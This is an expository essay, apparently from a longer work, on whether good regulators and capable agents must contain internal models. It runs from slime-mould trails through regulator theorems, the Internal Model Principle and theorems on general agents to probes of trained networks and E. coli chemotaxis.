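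Within 120 hours, 96% of the 24 slime moulds on clean agar reached the glucose, compared with 33% of the 24 on coated agar. Those on coated agar moved at about the same speed but spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already covered. The coating might have prevented them from sensing the glucose, so Reid and colleagues repeated the test without the trap. This time, 12 of 13 slime moulds on clean agar and 15 of 16 on coated agar reached the glucose. The trail therefore helps slime moulds escape the trap but isn't needed for following the glucose.

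Many wasp species also use chemicals to mark places they have visited. Such a mark meets the minimal conditions for representation fairly well, because it carries information about where the animal has been, the animal uses it, and it can be wrong. In Reid's dishes, for example, the coating marked ground as explored when the slime mould had never visited it.

The trail is harder to call a map. A map can be outside the body, as a navigator's chart is, and the parts of the trail are arranged as the visited places are, but only because they lie on those places. The slime mould has to touch each part to use it, and then learns only that something has been there before. It can't use the trail to compare two ways out of the trap before trying them, as a navigator could with a chart. A researcher with a photograph of the dish could make that comparison, and would then be using the trail as a map.

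Reid and colleagues say that slime moulds in other experiments construct a map, because they spread through a whole maze before withdrawing from the dead ends. But a slime mould that fills every corridor touches all of them at once, so it can find the connection between two pieces of food without a stored record of the layout. The trail in the trap is a record of the past, but the slime mould would leave it behind if someone moved it to a clean dish. A desert ant carries inside its body a running estimate of the direction and distance home, so an experimenter can move the ant and see where it goes when it uses that estimate.

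## Theorems that a good regulator must contain a model

The arguments about slime moulds and crossroads each apply to one task. Some theorems seem to prove that anything that steers well must contain a model of what it steers, whatever the task. The best known is by the engineer Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator, in their sense, keeps some outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does. The title became a slogan, but they proved something much weaker. The paper has over 1,700 citations, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024), and some writers still take the title literally. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which criticises arguments for machine consciousness, grants that regulation requires an internal model and adds that a thermostat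 contains a model of room temperature.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter fires at a passing pheasant. The hunter's brain is the regulator, and it has to respond to changes in the bird's angle, the wind and the light so that the shot hits. Conant and Ashby considered three measures of a regulator's success: whether the outcome is one of the good ones, how far outcomes typically stray from a wanted value, and how low the entropy of the outcomes is. They chose entropy, partly because it also works for outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a net.

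Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. If outcome z has probability p(z), the entropy is −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z) bits. It is zero when the outcome is always the same. The theorem is that, among the regulators that minimize this entropy, the simplest ones always give the same response to the same system state.

Suppose a room has a heater and a window, and the weather is equally likely to be cold, mild or sunny. On mild and sunny days the outdoor air is at a comfortable temperature, but on sunny days the sun overheats the room unless the window is open.

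| Weather | Run the heater | Do nothing | Open the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | cold | cold |
| Mild | hot | comfortable | comfortable |
| Sunny | hot | hot | comfortable |

A regulator that never acts produces the three outcomes equally often, so the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. One that runs the heater on cold days, does nothing on mild days and opens the window on sunny days always keeps the room comfortable, so the entropy is zero.

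The main step of the proof is that an optimal regulator never mixes responses that have different outcomes in the same state. Suppose the regulator tossed a coin on mild days to decide whether to run the heater or do nothing. The room would be comfortable five-sixths of the time and hot one-sixth of the time, with an entropy of 0.65 bits. Running the heater less often on those days would make the more common outcome even more frequent, which always lowers the entropy, so the coin-tossing regulator is not optimal.

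On mild days, tossing a coin between doing nothing and opening the window makes no difference to comfort. In their last step, Conant and Ashby remove this unnecessary randomness by picking one response and keeping to it. This leaves a rule that gives one response for each kind of weather, and they call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

### Why this falls short of the title

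The regulator that tosses a coin to choose between doing nothing and opening the window is as successful as any, but its response is not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that such regulators exist and called them "unnecessarily complex". So their theorem covers only some of the best regulators. It also doesn't apply to regulators that do well but could do slightly better, which include most real ones. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) sets the theorem aside as a guide to neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

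Calling any such rule a "model" is also very permissive. A regulator that opens the window on both mild and sunny days is optimal and simple, but its response doesn't distinguish the two. A rule can even give the same response to every state. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a perfect regulator, and it counts as a model of the hole's position because a constant function is still a function.

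A regulator can also achieve low entropy without succeeding. Suppose a more powerful heater makes the room hot even in cold weather. A hot room is then the only outcome possible every day, and running the heater all year achieves it. By the paper's definitions, a heater that is stuck on is an optimal regulator and a model of the weather.

The mathematician John Baez wrote in a 2016 blog post that he got stuck trying to read the paper. He complained that it uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and doesn't clearly state the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion. He also worked out his own guess at the core of the theorem.

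### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth also pointed out that Conant and Ashby introduce a regulator that receives information about disturbances, but their proof lets it respond directly to the system's state. A device that copied the state to its output would therefore count as a model. Wentworth first changed the set-up so that the regulator receives only data from which it could work out the state. The simplest optimal regulators then behave as if they worked out the state and responded to it. But a fixed table that lists a response for each possible set of data would behave the same way without working out the state.

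Wentworth then looked for conditions under which a regulator really has to store information about the state, and arrived at four:

- It makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in two stages, and the regulator has to keep what it needs from the earlier stage.
- Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can.
- The later information can set many different tasks.

Suppose a caretaker reads the weather instruments in the morning, writes a note and can't look at the instruments again. In the afternoon, someone gives the caretaker a task. If the task is always to keep the room comfortable, the caretaker need only write "cold" or "not cold", since opening the window is right on both mild and sunny days. If the task might instead be to protect seedlings from direct sun, the note must also distinguish sunny days from mild ones.

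When the instruments leave some doubt, the note has to record probabilities. "Probably sunny" is not enough if putting up a shade is worthwhile at an 80% chance of sun but not at 70%. Suppose that, for any two different sets of probabilities, the best action differs in at least one possible task. Then the shortest adequate note records the exact probability of each kind of weather, given the morning's readings. Wentworth calls this stored summary the model.

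This is a much better argument for an inner model, because it concerns what the regulator stores and not just how it behaves. But the note is a model only in a limited sense. It describes the state of the weather and needn't contain anything about what would happen if the caretaker opened the window. It could be in any code, so it needn't resemble its subject as a map does. An animal with enough memory could keep the raw readings instead.

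Wentworth judged success by expected utility (the average value of the outcomes) and was unsure whether the argument about imperfect information would also work for entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* has since given a proof for entropy.

### Integral control

Control engineers have a more rigorous theorem, the Internal Model Principle, which Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham published in 1976. It concerns controllers that reduce the error exactly to zero despite disturbances of a given kind. The simplest example is integral control, in which the controller acts on the accumulated error, as the improved thermostat does with its running total.

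Let x be the error, d a constant disturbance, u the controller's action and z the accumulated error. A prime marks a rate of change, and k is a positive number that sets how strongly the controller acts:

x' = −x + u + d

z' = x

u = −kz

The term −x means an error tends to shrink by itself. If d is 3 and the controller does nothing, x settles at 3. A controller that responds only to the present error, with u = −4x, reduces this to 0.6 but not to zero.

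With integral control, the system can come to rest only when z' is zero, and since z' = x, the error x must also be zero. The first equation becomes 0 = u + d, so u must be −d, which is −3 here. The accumulated error z is then 3/k. If k is 1, z settles at 3, the size of the disturbance, although the controller does not measure d.

The system comes to rest for any positive k. Combining the equations gives z'' + z' + kz = d, which also describes a damped spring under a constant pull. With k = 1 and both x and z starting at zero, the error rises to about 1.6 and z overshoots to about 3.5. By time 10, x is about 0.02 and z about 3.01. If the disturbance then stops, z is still close to 3, so the controller keeps pushing with no disturbance to oppose. This drives x below zero, and the negative errors gradually bring z back down.

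The error must rise at first, because the controller cannot act until there is an error. Conant and Ashby therefore called this kind of regulation primitive. A centre in a cow's brain produces heat when its blood cools, but the cow's skin normally senses cold air first, so the cow can respond before its blood temperature falls.

### The Internal Model Principle

Once the error is zero, the controller receives no signal but still has to push with a force of −3, so it must be able to produce a constant output by itself. A constant disturbance obeys the equation d' = 0, and when there is no error, the accumulated total obeys the same equation, z' = 0. This shared equation is the "internal model" in the internal model principle.

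A different kind of disturbance requires a different model. Suppose d = 3 sin t. With k = 1, the error swings by 3 in each direction under the integral controller, but by only about 2.1 with no control. To cancel this disturbance completely, the controller must contain an oscillator with the same period.

The principle applies to a controller that has to deal with a class of disturbances. Someone who knew that d would always be 3 could fix u at −3 and leave out the running total. The controller must also keep working if the thing it controls changes slightly. Integral control meets this requirement, since the system would still settle at x = 0 and u = −3 if the first equation had −2x in place of −x. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) explains that the controller must therefore model whatever generates the disturbances. It needs no model of the thing it controls, beyond what is necessary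 to keep the system stable.

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* gives a short derivation of the linear case and suggests that the result is close to trivial, because it shows only that one notion of containing a model is equivalent to another. But the simplest case does show that the controller needs memory. A controller that responded only to the present error would give the same output whenever the error was zero, so it could not give −3 when the disturbance is 3 and −5 when it is 5. For a constant disturbance, remembering one number is enough.

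Wonham later extended the principle to systems that needn't be linear. Thobani lists four assumptions of the 2018 version, all of which the integral controller satisfies for constant disturbances:

- *Internal stability.* The state of the source of disturbances determines the states of the controller and of the thing it controls. When d is 3, for instance, they settle at z = 3 and x = 0.
- *Detectability.* While regulation is perfect, the sequence of controller states would be enough to work out the source's initial state. A z that stays at 3 reveals that d is 3.
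- *Perfect regulation.* The system reaches its target states and stays there, at least in the long run.
- *Error feedback.* While the system is in a target state, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.

The conclusion is that different states of the source correspond to different states of the controller, and that the controller's states change in step with the source's.

The error-feedback assumption excludes many ordinary controllers. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, point out that it fails when there is noise and the target includes a margin for error. A thermostat that has to keep a room between 19 and 25 °C must respond to a draught before the room gets colder than 19 °C. Even while the room is within the range, then, the thermostat's next state depends on more than its present one.

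### A bicycle spring and a rock

Thobani's bicycle spring counts as a model of the ground even when all four assumptions hold. The ground under the front wheel is the source of disturbances, the spring is the controller, and the target is a level frame. The assumptions hold if, for example, each rise in the ground is half the previous one until the ground becomes flat.

The spring matches the ground only because the ground is pressing on it, so it would stop tracing the bumps if someone lifted the wheel. A defender of the principle might therefore add that the source must not affect the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani answers with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave throws the rock up the beach if the wave is high and drags it to the seabed if the wave is low, and the rock stays where that wave leaves it. Radioactive decay in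 the rock serves as a clock.

If we number the waves from zero, the even-numbered waves are high when the rock is on the beach, and the odd-numbered waves are high when it is on the seabed. We can therefore group "beach, even" with "seabed, odd" as the rock's state for a high wave, and the other two combinations as its state for a low wave. Grouped this way, the rock's states match the waves perfectly, although no wave has touched it since the first.

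Thobani adds that a person couldn't generally use such a match to predict the waves, because the clock has infinitely many states and each group would be an infinite list. But in this example, anyone who could count the ticks could tell odd from even. The stronger point is that the rock doesn't use the match for anything.

In Thobani's view, a real model may need to be partly independent of its subject, besides making usable predictions. The integral controller does better than the spring by this standard. Its total persists when the error is zero and determines what the controller does. One could say the total predicts that the disturbance will stay as it is. But the controller can't use the total to try out an action before taking it, which Craik saw as the main advantage of having a model.

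### A theorem about every good regulator

Virgo and colleagues keep the claim that every good regulator must contain a model, but they change what "model" means. For them, a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its states as beliefs about its environment. They assume that time passes in steps and that nothing happens by chance. In each step, the regulator acts according to its state, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and the regulator's state changes in response.

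An on-off thermostat can illustrate the theorem. Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off when it reads 24 °C or more and on when it reads 20 °C or less. Between those readings, it leaves the heater as it is.

The *good set* contains every combination of agent and environment that the observer counts as success. Here that means any temperature from 19 to 25 °C, with the heater on or off. The system can leave the good set, since a room at 25 °C with the heater on will be at 26 °C a minute later.

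A *regulating set* is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. One such set consists of "on" with 20, 21, 22 or 23 °C, and "off" with 21, 22, 23 or 24 °C. The system goes from "on" at 23 °C to "off" at 24 °C, and from "off" at 21 °C to "on" at 20 °C. An agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

The *belief map* assigns each agent state the environment states paired with it in the regulating set. When the thermostat is on, the observer interprets it as believing that the room is between 20 and 23 °C, and when it is off, between 21 and 24 °C.

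These beliefs are *consistent* if they change as a careful reasoner's would. Someone who knew that the room was between 20 and 23 °C and that the heater was on would expect 21 to 24 °C a minute later. A reading of 24 °C would then narrow that range to 24 °C. The thermostat switches off at this reading, and the belief attributed to it becomes 21 to 24 °C. This is vaguer than the reading allows, but the definition lets a reasoner forget details as long as it doesn't exclude a temperature that the room might really have.

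The observer also attributes a goal to the agent, in this case keeping the room between 19 and 25 °C. The theorem is that a set is a regulating set if and only if the beliefs derived from it are consistent, always satisfy the goal, and are non-empty in at least one state. An observer can therefore interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment. The proof is short because the belief map contains the same information as the regulating set, sorted by the agent's state.

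The theorem needs neither Conant and Ashby's simplicity condition nor the assumptions of the Internal Model Principle. It also covers an organism that regulates its own body temperature, because the good set can include states of the agent. Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend the theorem to systems with chance events.

The drawback of this generality is that the model depends partly on the observer, who chooses the good set and the regulating set. For example, the thermostat also has a larger regulating set, in which "on" goes with 19 to 24 °C and "off" with 20 to 25 °C. An observer who chose that set would attribute vaguer beliefs to the same device. Virgo and colleagues compare this to Dennett's intentional stance, but insist that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system.

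Some of these models are trivial. A doorstop that holds a door open is a good regulator with only one state. The observer can attribute to it the belief that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open, but this belief never changes. A detective is at the other extreme. If two of five suspects turn out to have alibis, the detective's state changes, and the belief the observer can attribute to the detective narrows to the other three. Virgo and colleagues place Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's agent somewhere between the doorstop and the detective. That removes the apparent conflict with the theorem, but they offer no measure of how trivial a model is, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular animal is more like the doorstop or the detective.

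In the companion paper, Baltieri and colleagues connect this approach to the Internal Model Principle. They show that a controller with a model in the principle's sense can also be interpreted as a very simple reasoner. Its beliefs change over time to track the hidden state, but its observations don't affect them, as one would expect of a controller that no longer receives an error signal.

### Which thermostats have a model

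Whether a thermostat has a model depends on how "model" is defined and on whether the thermostat is a simple on-off one or has integral action, like the earlier example.

If the outdoor temperature is the state of the system, the integral thermostat is a model in Conant and Ashby's sense once it has settled, because its heat output is a function of that temperature. The on-off thermostat is not a model, because it keeps switching between two responses in the same weather. Their theorem doesn't require it to be one, because the room temperature keeps cycling, which makes its entropy higher than necessary.

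The Internal Model Principle gives the same division for a different reason. Ruffini notes that a simple on-off thermostat has no integrator and doesn't hold the temperature exactly, while one with integral action has the necessary model. That model represents constant disturbances, although *From Maps to Metabolism* claims it represents the room temperature. By Thobani's stricter standard, the on-off thermostat has no model, and it is doubtful that the integral thermostat has one, because its only prediction is that nothing will change.

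Both thermostats have models under Virgo and colleagues' definition. The on-off thermostat's model is nearly trivial, since the beliefs attributed to it when on and when off differ by only one degree at each end.

Ruffini also defines a model broadly. A regulator contains a model of the world if knowing how the regulator works would shorten the shortest complete description of the world. Ruffini proves that if switching on a regulator makes the record of outcomes much simpler, explanations in which the regulator and the world share little information are very improbable. The on-off thermostat meets this definition because its design reflects the facts that heaters warm rooms and that weather changes slowly. But this information can be in the fixed design and needn't be in any state that changes with the room. The wiring of a vehicle that turns toward light would presumably meet the definition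 too.

Wentworth's theorem gives no reason to expect a stored model in either thermostat. Turning the dial sets a new task, but the thermostat can measure the room's temperature at that moment and doesn't need a summary of earlier readings. A later theorem, however, shows how to recover a world model from the policy of an agent that has to pursue many goals, each requiring several steps.

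## Agents that pursue many goals: a theorem and trained networks

Unlike a thermostat, an agent with many goals must sometimes act differently in the same place depending on its goal, as the courier does at the crossroads. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if such an agent is competent enough at goals with several steps, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its surroundings work. They present this as a reply to Brooks's view that the world is its own best model.

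A world model here is an estimate, for every state and action, of how likely each next state is. This is closer to Craik's small-scale models than to the models in the earlier regulator theorems.

### The setting

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always knows which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes.

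A goal is a condition that the agent must bring about now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. A competent robot's choice depends on how likely the repair is to work, so an observer can infer something about that likelihood from the choice.

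The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem requires this for every goal up to depth n, and assumes that the agent doesn't choose at random. It assumes nothing about the agent's parts or training.

### How choices reveal a probability

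Suppose a robot can push a heavy door, flash a lamp or beep. Each push opens the door with probability 0.7, and the door then swings shut. An experimenter gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. The robot must either flash or beep, then push the door ten times. If it flashed, it succeeds when the door opens at most seven times. If it beeped, it succeeds when the door opens more than seven times. The robot can't control how often the door opens, so its only real decision is whether to bet on at most seven openings by flashing or on more than seven by beeping.

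Flashing succeeds with probability 0.62 and beeping with probability 0.38, so a perfect robot flashes. If the experimenter lowers the limit from seven to six, the probabilities become 0.35 and 0.65, and the robot beeps. It beeps for every limit up to six and flashes for every limit from seven upward. The switch happens at seven, the median number of openings, and dividing by ten gives an estimate of 0.7. The experimenter can find this by asking for the robot's first action under each limit, without seeing it push the door.

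A less competent robot may switch at the wrong limit. With a δ of 0.5, it may choose an alternative that is only half as likely to succeed as the other, so it could switch at six, seven or eight. The estimate would then be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. Longer goals reduce this uncertainty, because the proportion of openings varies less over many pushes. The experimenter obtains a complete world model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

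Each push adds two sub-goals to the sequence, getting to the door and getting the required result, and the opening signal adds one more. Ten pushes therefore make a goal of depth 21. The theorem states that the error in the estimate of P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.24 at n = 11 (five pushes) and about 0.07 at n = 101 (fifty pushes). Even an agent with a failure rate of δ = 0.9 would reveal P to within about 0.07 if it kept to that rate for goals of depth 901. But for a rare event with P = 0.01, the permitted error at δ = 0.1 and n = 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than P itself, so the agent's choices needn't show that the event can happen at all.

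These goals are complicated, since "at most seven openings in ten pushes" covers 968 different sequences of results. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that goals with only two sequences are enough. For example, the robot might succeed either by flashing and having the door open three times in a row (probability 0.34) or by beeping and having it stay shut once (probability 0.30). A perfect robot flashes. If flashing instead requires four openings in a row, its probability of success falls to 0.24 and the robot beeps. These two choices alone place P between 0.68 and 0.72.

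### Goals that take one step

The result does not hold if every goal concerns only what happens immediately after the next action. Suppose the experimenter only asks the robot to get the door open at once. If pushing works better than any other action, the robot pushes, whether pushing works 70% or 20% of the time. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices on all such goals may leave a transition probability completely unknown. Their proof uses an environment where every action has the same effects. All choices are then equally good, whatever the probabilities are, so any record of perfect choices is compatible with any value of P.

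The light-seeking vehicle has only one kind of target and never has to plan beyond its next turn, so it is not a counterexample to the main theorem.

An agent that perfectly pursues a single long-term goal reveals only a little about its environment. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), the information in such an agent's policy equals the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits, exactly enough to list one action for each state. A world model of the same environment has to give the probabilities of the next states for each of the 100 combinations of state and action. To recover that much detail, an experimenter needs to see how the agent's choices change with its goal.

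### An experiment with a known model

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment of this size, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of random movement, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

With 500 steps of training, the average error was 0.171 for goals of depth 10 and 0.155 for goals of depth 600. With 10,000 steps, the averages were 0.066 and 0.031. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition on δ. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging for practical use, since real agents are unlikely to be reliable on every goal.

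For the agents with the most training, the error hardly fell once the goals were deeper than about 100, probably because the procedure had by then recovered what the agents had learned, including their mistakes. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations about a hundred times on average. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from a hundred tries is typically off by about 0.03.

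Richens and colleagues gave each agent an explicit model, which the agent learned from its training steps and used to plan. The experiment shows that the recovery procedure can find a model known to be there using only the agent's choices. It is not evidence that agents without a built-in model develop one.

### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can always tell where it is. Cifuentes drops both assumptions, but the extended theorem requires δ to be below 0.5. This is because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between flashing and beeping always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing about the door. The extended theorem also allows larger errors, with a bound of 0.12 instead of 0.07 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and fifty pushes.

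The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. A robot that can't detect the door can wander and act randomly until it happens to have pushed the door ten times, and it may achieve its goal without knowing it. The robot needs knowledge only for its first signal, since it has to know how often the door opens to give the right one reliably. The theorem doesn't explain how a robot that can't detect the door could learn this.

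Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes. If everything looks the same, a perfect agent doesn't need to know anything about the transitions. The result might also fail if the agent has to achieve its goals quickly, because wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy.

Nayebi (2026) takes a different approach to hidden states in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asking what the agent must remember. Suppose a robot faces two corridors that look identical, but pushing the door at the end works 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other. The robot has to bet on whether a push will work. If its memory is in the same state in both corridors, it must bet the same way in both, and on average it falls at least 44% short of the best possible robot. A robot that does better must remember something that distinguishes the corridors.

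*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for an agent that moves between environments without being told which one it is in. If two environments require different actions at a bottleneck that every good route passes through, the agent's memory at that point must usually differ between them. The agent therefore needs memory, but one bit recording which corridor or building it is in could be enough.

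To recover transition probabilities from the memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that it already contains enough information to estimate how well each action would do on a range of one-step test goals. Most of the result comes from this assumption, because an action's value for such a goal can be the probability of a particular result.

### Whether real agents are competent enough

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to requiring an agent to be competent at every goal up to a given depth. They prove that any imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and present state will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. Real agents are good at some things and bad at others, so poor performance in one area can make a guarantee about the whole model worthless.

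The objection weakens the claim that real agents must have accurate models of everything around them, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which fixes the depth in advance and whose proof uses only a small set of goals for each transition. For example, a robot can be excellent at getting through doors even if its model of lifts is wrong. Lu and colleagues therefore test the agent on one transition at a time, using goals whose chance of success depends only on that transition. Their procedure needs the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a known environment but can't reveal an unknown one.

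*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Richens co-wrote, proves the more limited claim that agents able to carry out intentions expressed in language must have partial world models. These models cover the states and actions relevant to those intentions. In the paper's tabletop robot tasks, planning with partial models earned higher rewards than planning with full ones.

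### Recovering a model, storing one and using one

Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A policy is the choices the agent would make for every goal and history, and very different mechanisms could produce such a policy.

A robot could answer the experimenter's questions about the door from a printed table that lists "beep" for limits from zero to six and "flash" for limits from seven to ten. The experimenter could recover the estimate of 0.7 from these answers, although the number is nowhere in the table. Another robot could store 0.7 and calculate each answer from it. The two robots would make the same choices, so no test with the same goals could distinguish them.

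An experimenter can tell the two robots apart by altering their insides. If the experimenter changes the stored number to 0.4, the calculating robot will start flashing at four instead of seven, and will also change its plans for any other task that involves the door. Changing one entry in the other robot's table changes only one answer. If the table robot also had the number 0.7 written on a part that no other part used, the experimenter could read it, but changing it would not affect the robot's behaviour.

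No real agent could have a table for every goal. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A capable agent must therefore use something more compact, and a stored model from which it works out its choices is an obvious candidate. But like Wentworth's argument, this one depends on how much storage the tables would need, which isn't part of the theorem. Instead of a model, the agent might have many overlapping rules of thumb, each covering a large family of goals.

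Richens and colleagues also argue that a capable agent's world model must be encoded in its activations, the momentary values of the units in its network, because these determine the policy. This is true only if we consider the activations for all possible goals together. While the agent pursues one goal, its activations only need to determine the next action, and information about other transitions may remain in the strengths of the network's connections.

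The conference version of the paper is titled *General agents need world models*, with "need" in place of "contain". "Contain" describes the result better, provided it means that the information is in the agent's choices, because "need" suggests that the agent depends on a model to make them. The way the field uses "world model" doesn't make this distinction clear. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model.

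### Inside trained networks

To find out what a trained network stores, researchers often train a smaller program, called a decoder, to read some fact about the surroundings from the network's activations. As with brain recordings, a successful reading doesn't show that the network uses the information, and a powerful decoder may even compute part of the answer itself. Researchers therefore also change the activations and watch what the network does.

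Richens and colleagues warn that the second step risks circular reasoning, because a network that responds sensibly to such changes must already have a causal model. But this doesn't seem to undermine the experiments, because the researchers running them don't have to assume a sensible response. The change might have no effect at all.

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated blind agents to travel to a point at a given distance and direction in buildings that were new to them. The agents sensed only their own movement, and their general-purpose networks had no built-in map. They still reached about 95% of their targets, and used memories of up to about a thousand steps. A decoder trained on an agent's memory could draw a rough plan of the space around the agent's path. A new agent given the memory from a completed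 journey could take shortcuts.

The decoded plan shows that the memory contained information about the layout, and the shortcuts show that another agent could learn to use it. Neither result shows that the original agent steered by the layout. The agents tended to follow walls, and an agent can often get around obstacles by heading for the target and following any wall in its way. This requires keeping track of the target's direction, but not a map. A stronger test would move a wall in the stored layout, but not the real wall, and check whether the agent changes its path.

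Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) made a change of this kind in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a network to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. They never gave it a board, but a decoder could read the positions of the pieces from its activations. When the researchers altered the activations to change a piece on the represented board, the network's predictions shifted toward moves that would be legal on the altered board. So the network used the information the decoder had found. But this information represented the present state of the game, which Richens and colleagues distinguish from a model that predicts the results of actions. The network also had no target, since it was not trained to win.

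*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that does pursue a target. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network learned by trial and error, and its designers gave it no explicit model of the game.

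Decoders could predict from the network's activations which way the agent would later step onto each square and push each box. These plans developed over several rounds of internal processing, and extra rounds before the first move helped the network solve more puzzles. Bush and colleagues then altered the activations to encode a different plan, such as a longer route when a shorter one was available. The agent often followed the new plan, which shows that the network used the plans it stored.

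A plan specifies what the agent will do, but it isn't a model of what would happen if the agent did something else. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) studied how a Sokoban network of the same general type produces such plans. They found connections that encode how each move changes a position. The network uses these connections to extend possible paths forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares, and it drops paths that run into obstacles. The connections hold part of a world model in the theorem's sense, but they are fixed, while the plan is in the network's changing activations.

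The network's designers gave it some help by arranging its units in a grid that matches the squares of the puzzle. It also receives the whole board as input at every step, so it doesn't have to store the positions of the walls. The Sokoban studies are therefore good evidence that training can produce an inner model of the consequences of actions, but they don't show that an agent must store a map of its surroundings. The blind agents did have to store any information they had about the layout, but the evidence that they used their maps is weaker.

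## Experiments that identify the steering rule: bacteria, ball catchers and dragonflies

Researchers can change a plan stored inside a trained network. With living things, they more often change what the organism senses, for example by making a ball fall in an impossible way, and then see which steering rule fits its movements. The main question is whether the rule involves prediction. A reactive rule turns present signals, or a short record of recent ones, into movement. A predictive rule uses an estimate of something that hasn't happened yet, such as where the ball will land. *Humans Use Predictive Gaze Strategies to Target Waypoints for Steering* describes a classification by the psychologists Zhao and Warren that also allows for hybrids of the two.

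### A bacterium that compares now with a few seconds ago

The gut bacterium *E. coli* finds its way toward food although it can't choose a direction. It swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles, and after each tumble it sets off in a random new direction. It steers only by changing how often it tumbles. When the concentration of food is rising, it tumbles less often, so runs toward food last longer.

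Suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometres a second, and half its runs head straight toward the food and half directly away from it. If the runs toward the food last 1.5 seconds and the runs away last one second, each pair takes the cell 30 micrometres forward and 20 back. It gains 10 micrometres every 2.5 seconds, an average of 4 micrometres a second.

To do this, the cell detects whether the concentration is rising by comparing the present concentration with that of a few seconds earlier. If experimenters raise the concentration everywhere at once, so that no direction leads to more food, the cells still tumble less for a while, as if they were approaching a source, and then return to their usual rate. Biologists call this return adaptation, and it is exact if the final rate equals the original one. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains that exact adaptation allows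 the cell to sense gradients. A cell that kept tumbling less in rich surroundings could not reduce its tumbling much further in response to another rise.

Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed how the cell does this. In their model, each food receptor, with its attached enzymes, is either active or inactive. Active receptors send a signal that makes the cell tumble. Food makes receptors less likely to be active, so the cell tumbles less. An enzyme called CheR steadily attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more likely to be active. A second enzyme, CheB, removes methyl groups, but only from active receptors. When food increases, fewer receptors are active, so CheB removes methyl groups more slowly while CheR keeps attaching them. The methyl groups accumulate until they cancel the effect of the extra food.

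In the simplest version of the model, a receptor is either methylated or not. If M is the amount of methylated receptor and A is the total activity, then

dM/dt = R − B × A/(K + A)

Methylation stops changing when the activity A = KR/(B − R), where R is the constant rate at which CheR works, B is the fastest rate at which CheB could work, and K is the activity at which CheB reaches half that rate. The concentration of food doesn't appear in this formula, so the activity always returns to the same level. If R is 1, B is 3 and K is 2, that level is 1. Suppose extra food pushes the activity down to 0.5. CheB then works at a rate of only 0.6, so methylation rises, initially at a rate of 0.4, until the activity is back at 1. In a cell with 50% more CheR, R is 1.5 and the activity settles at 2. That cell tumbles more often, but its activity also returns to its usual level after every change.

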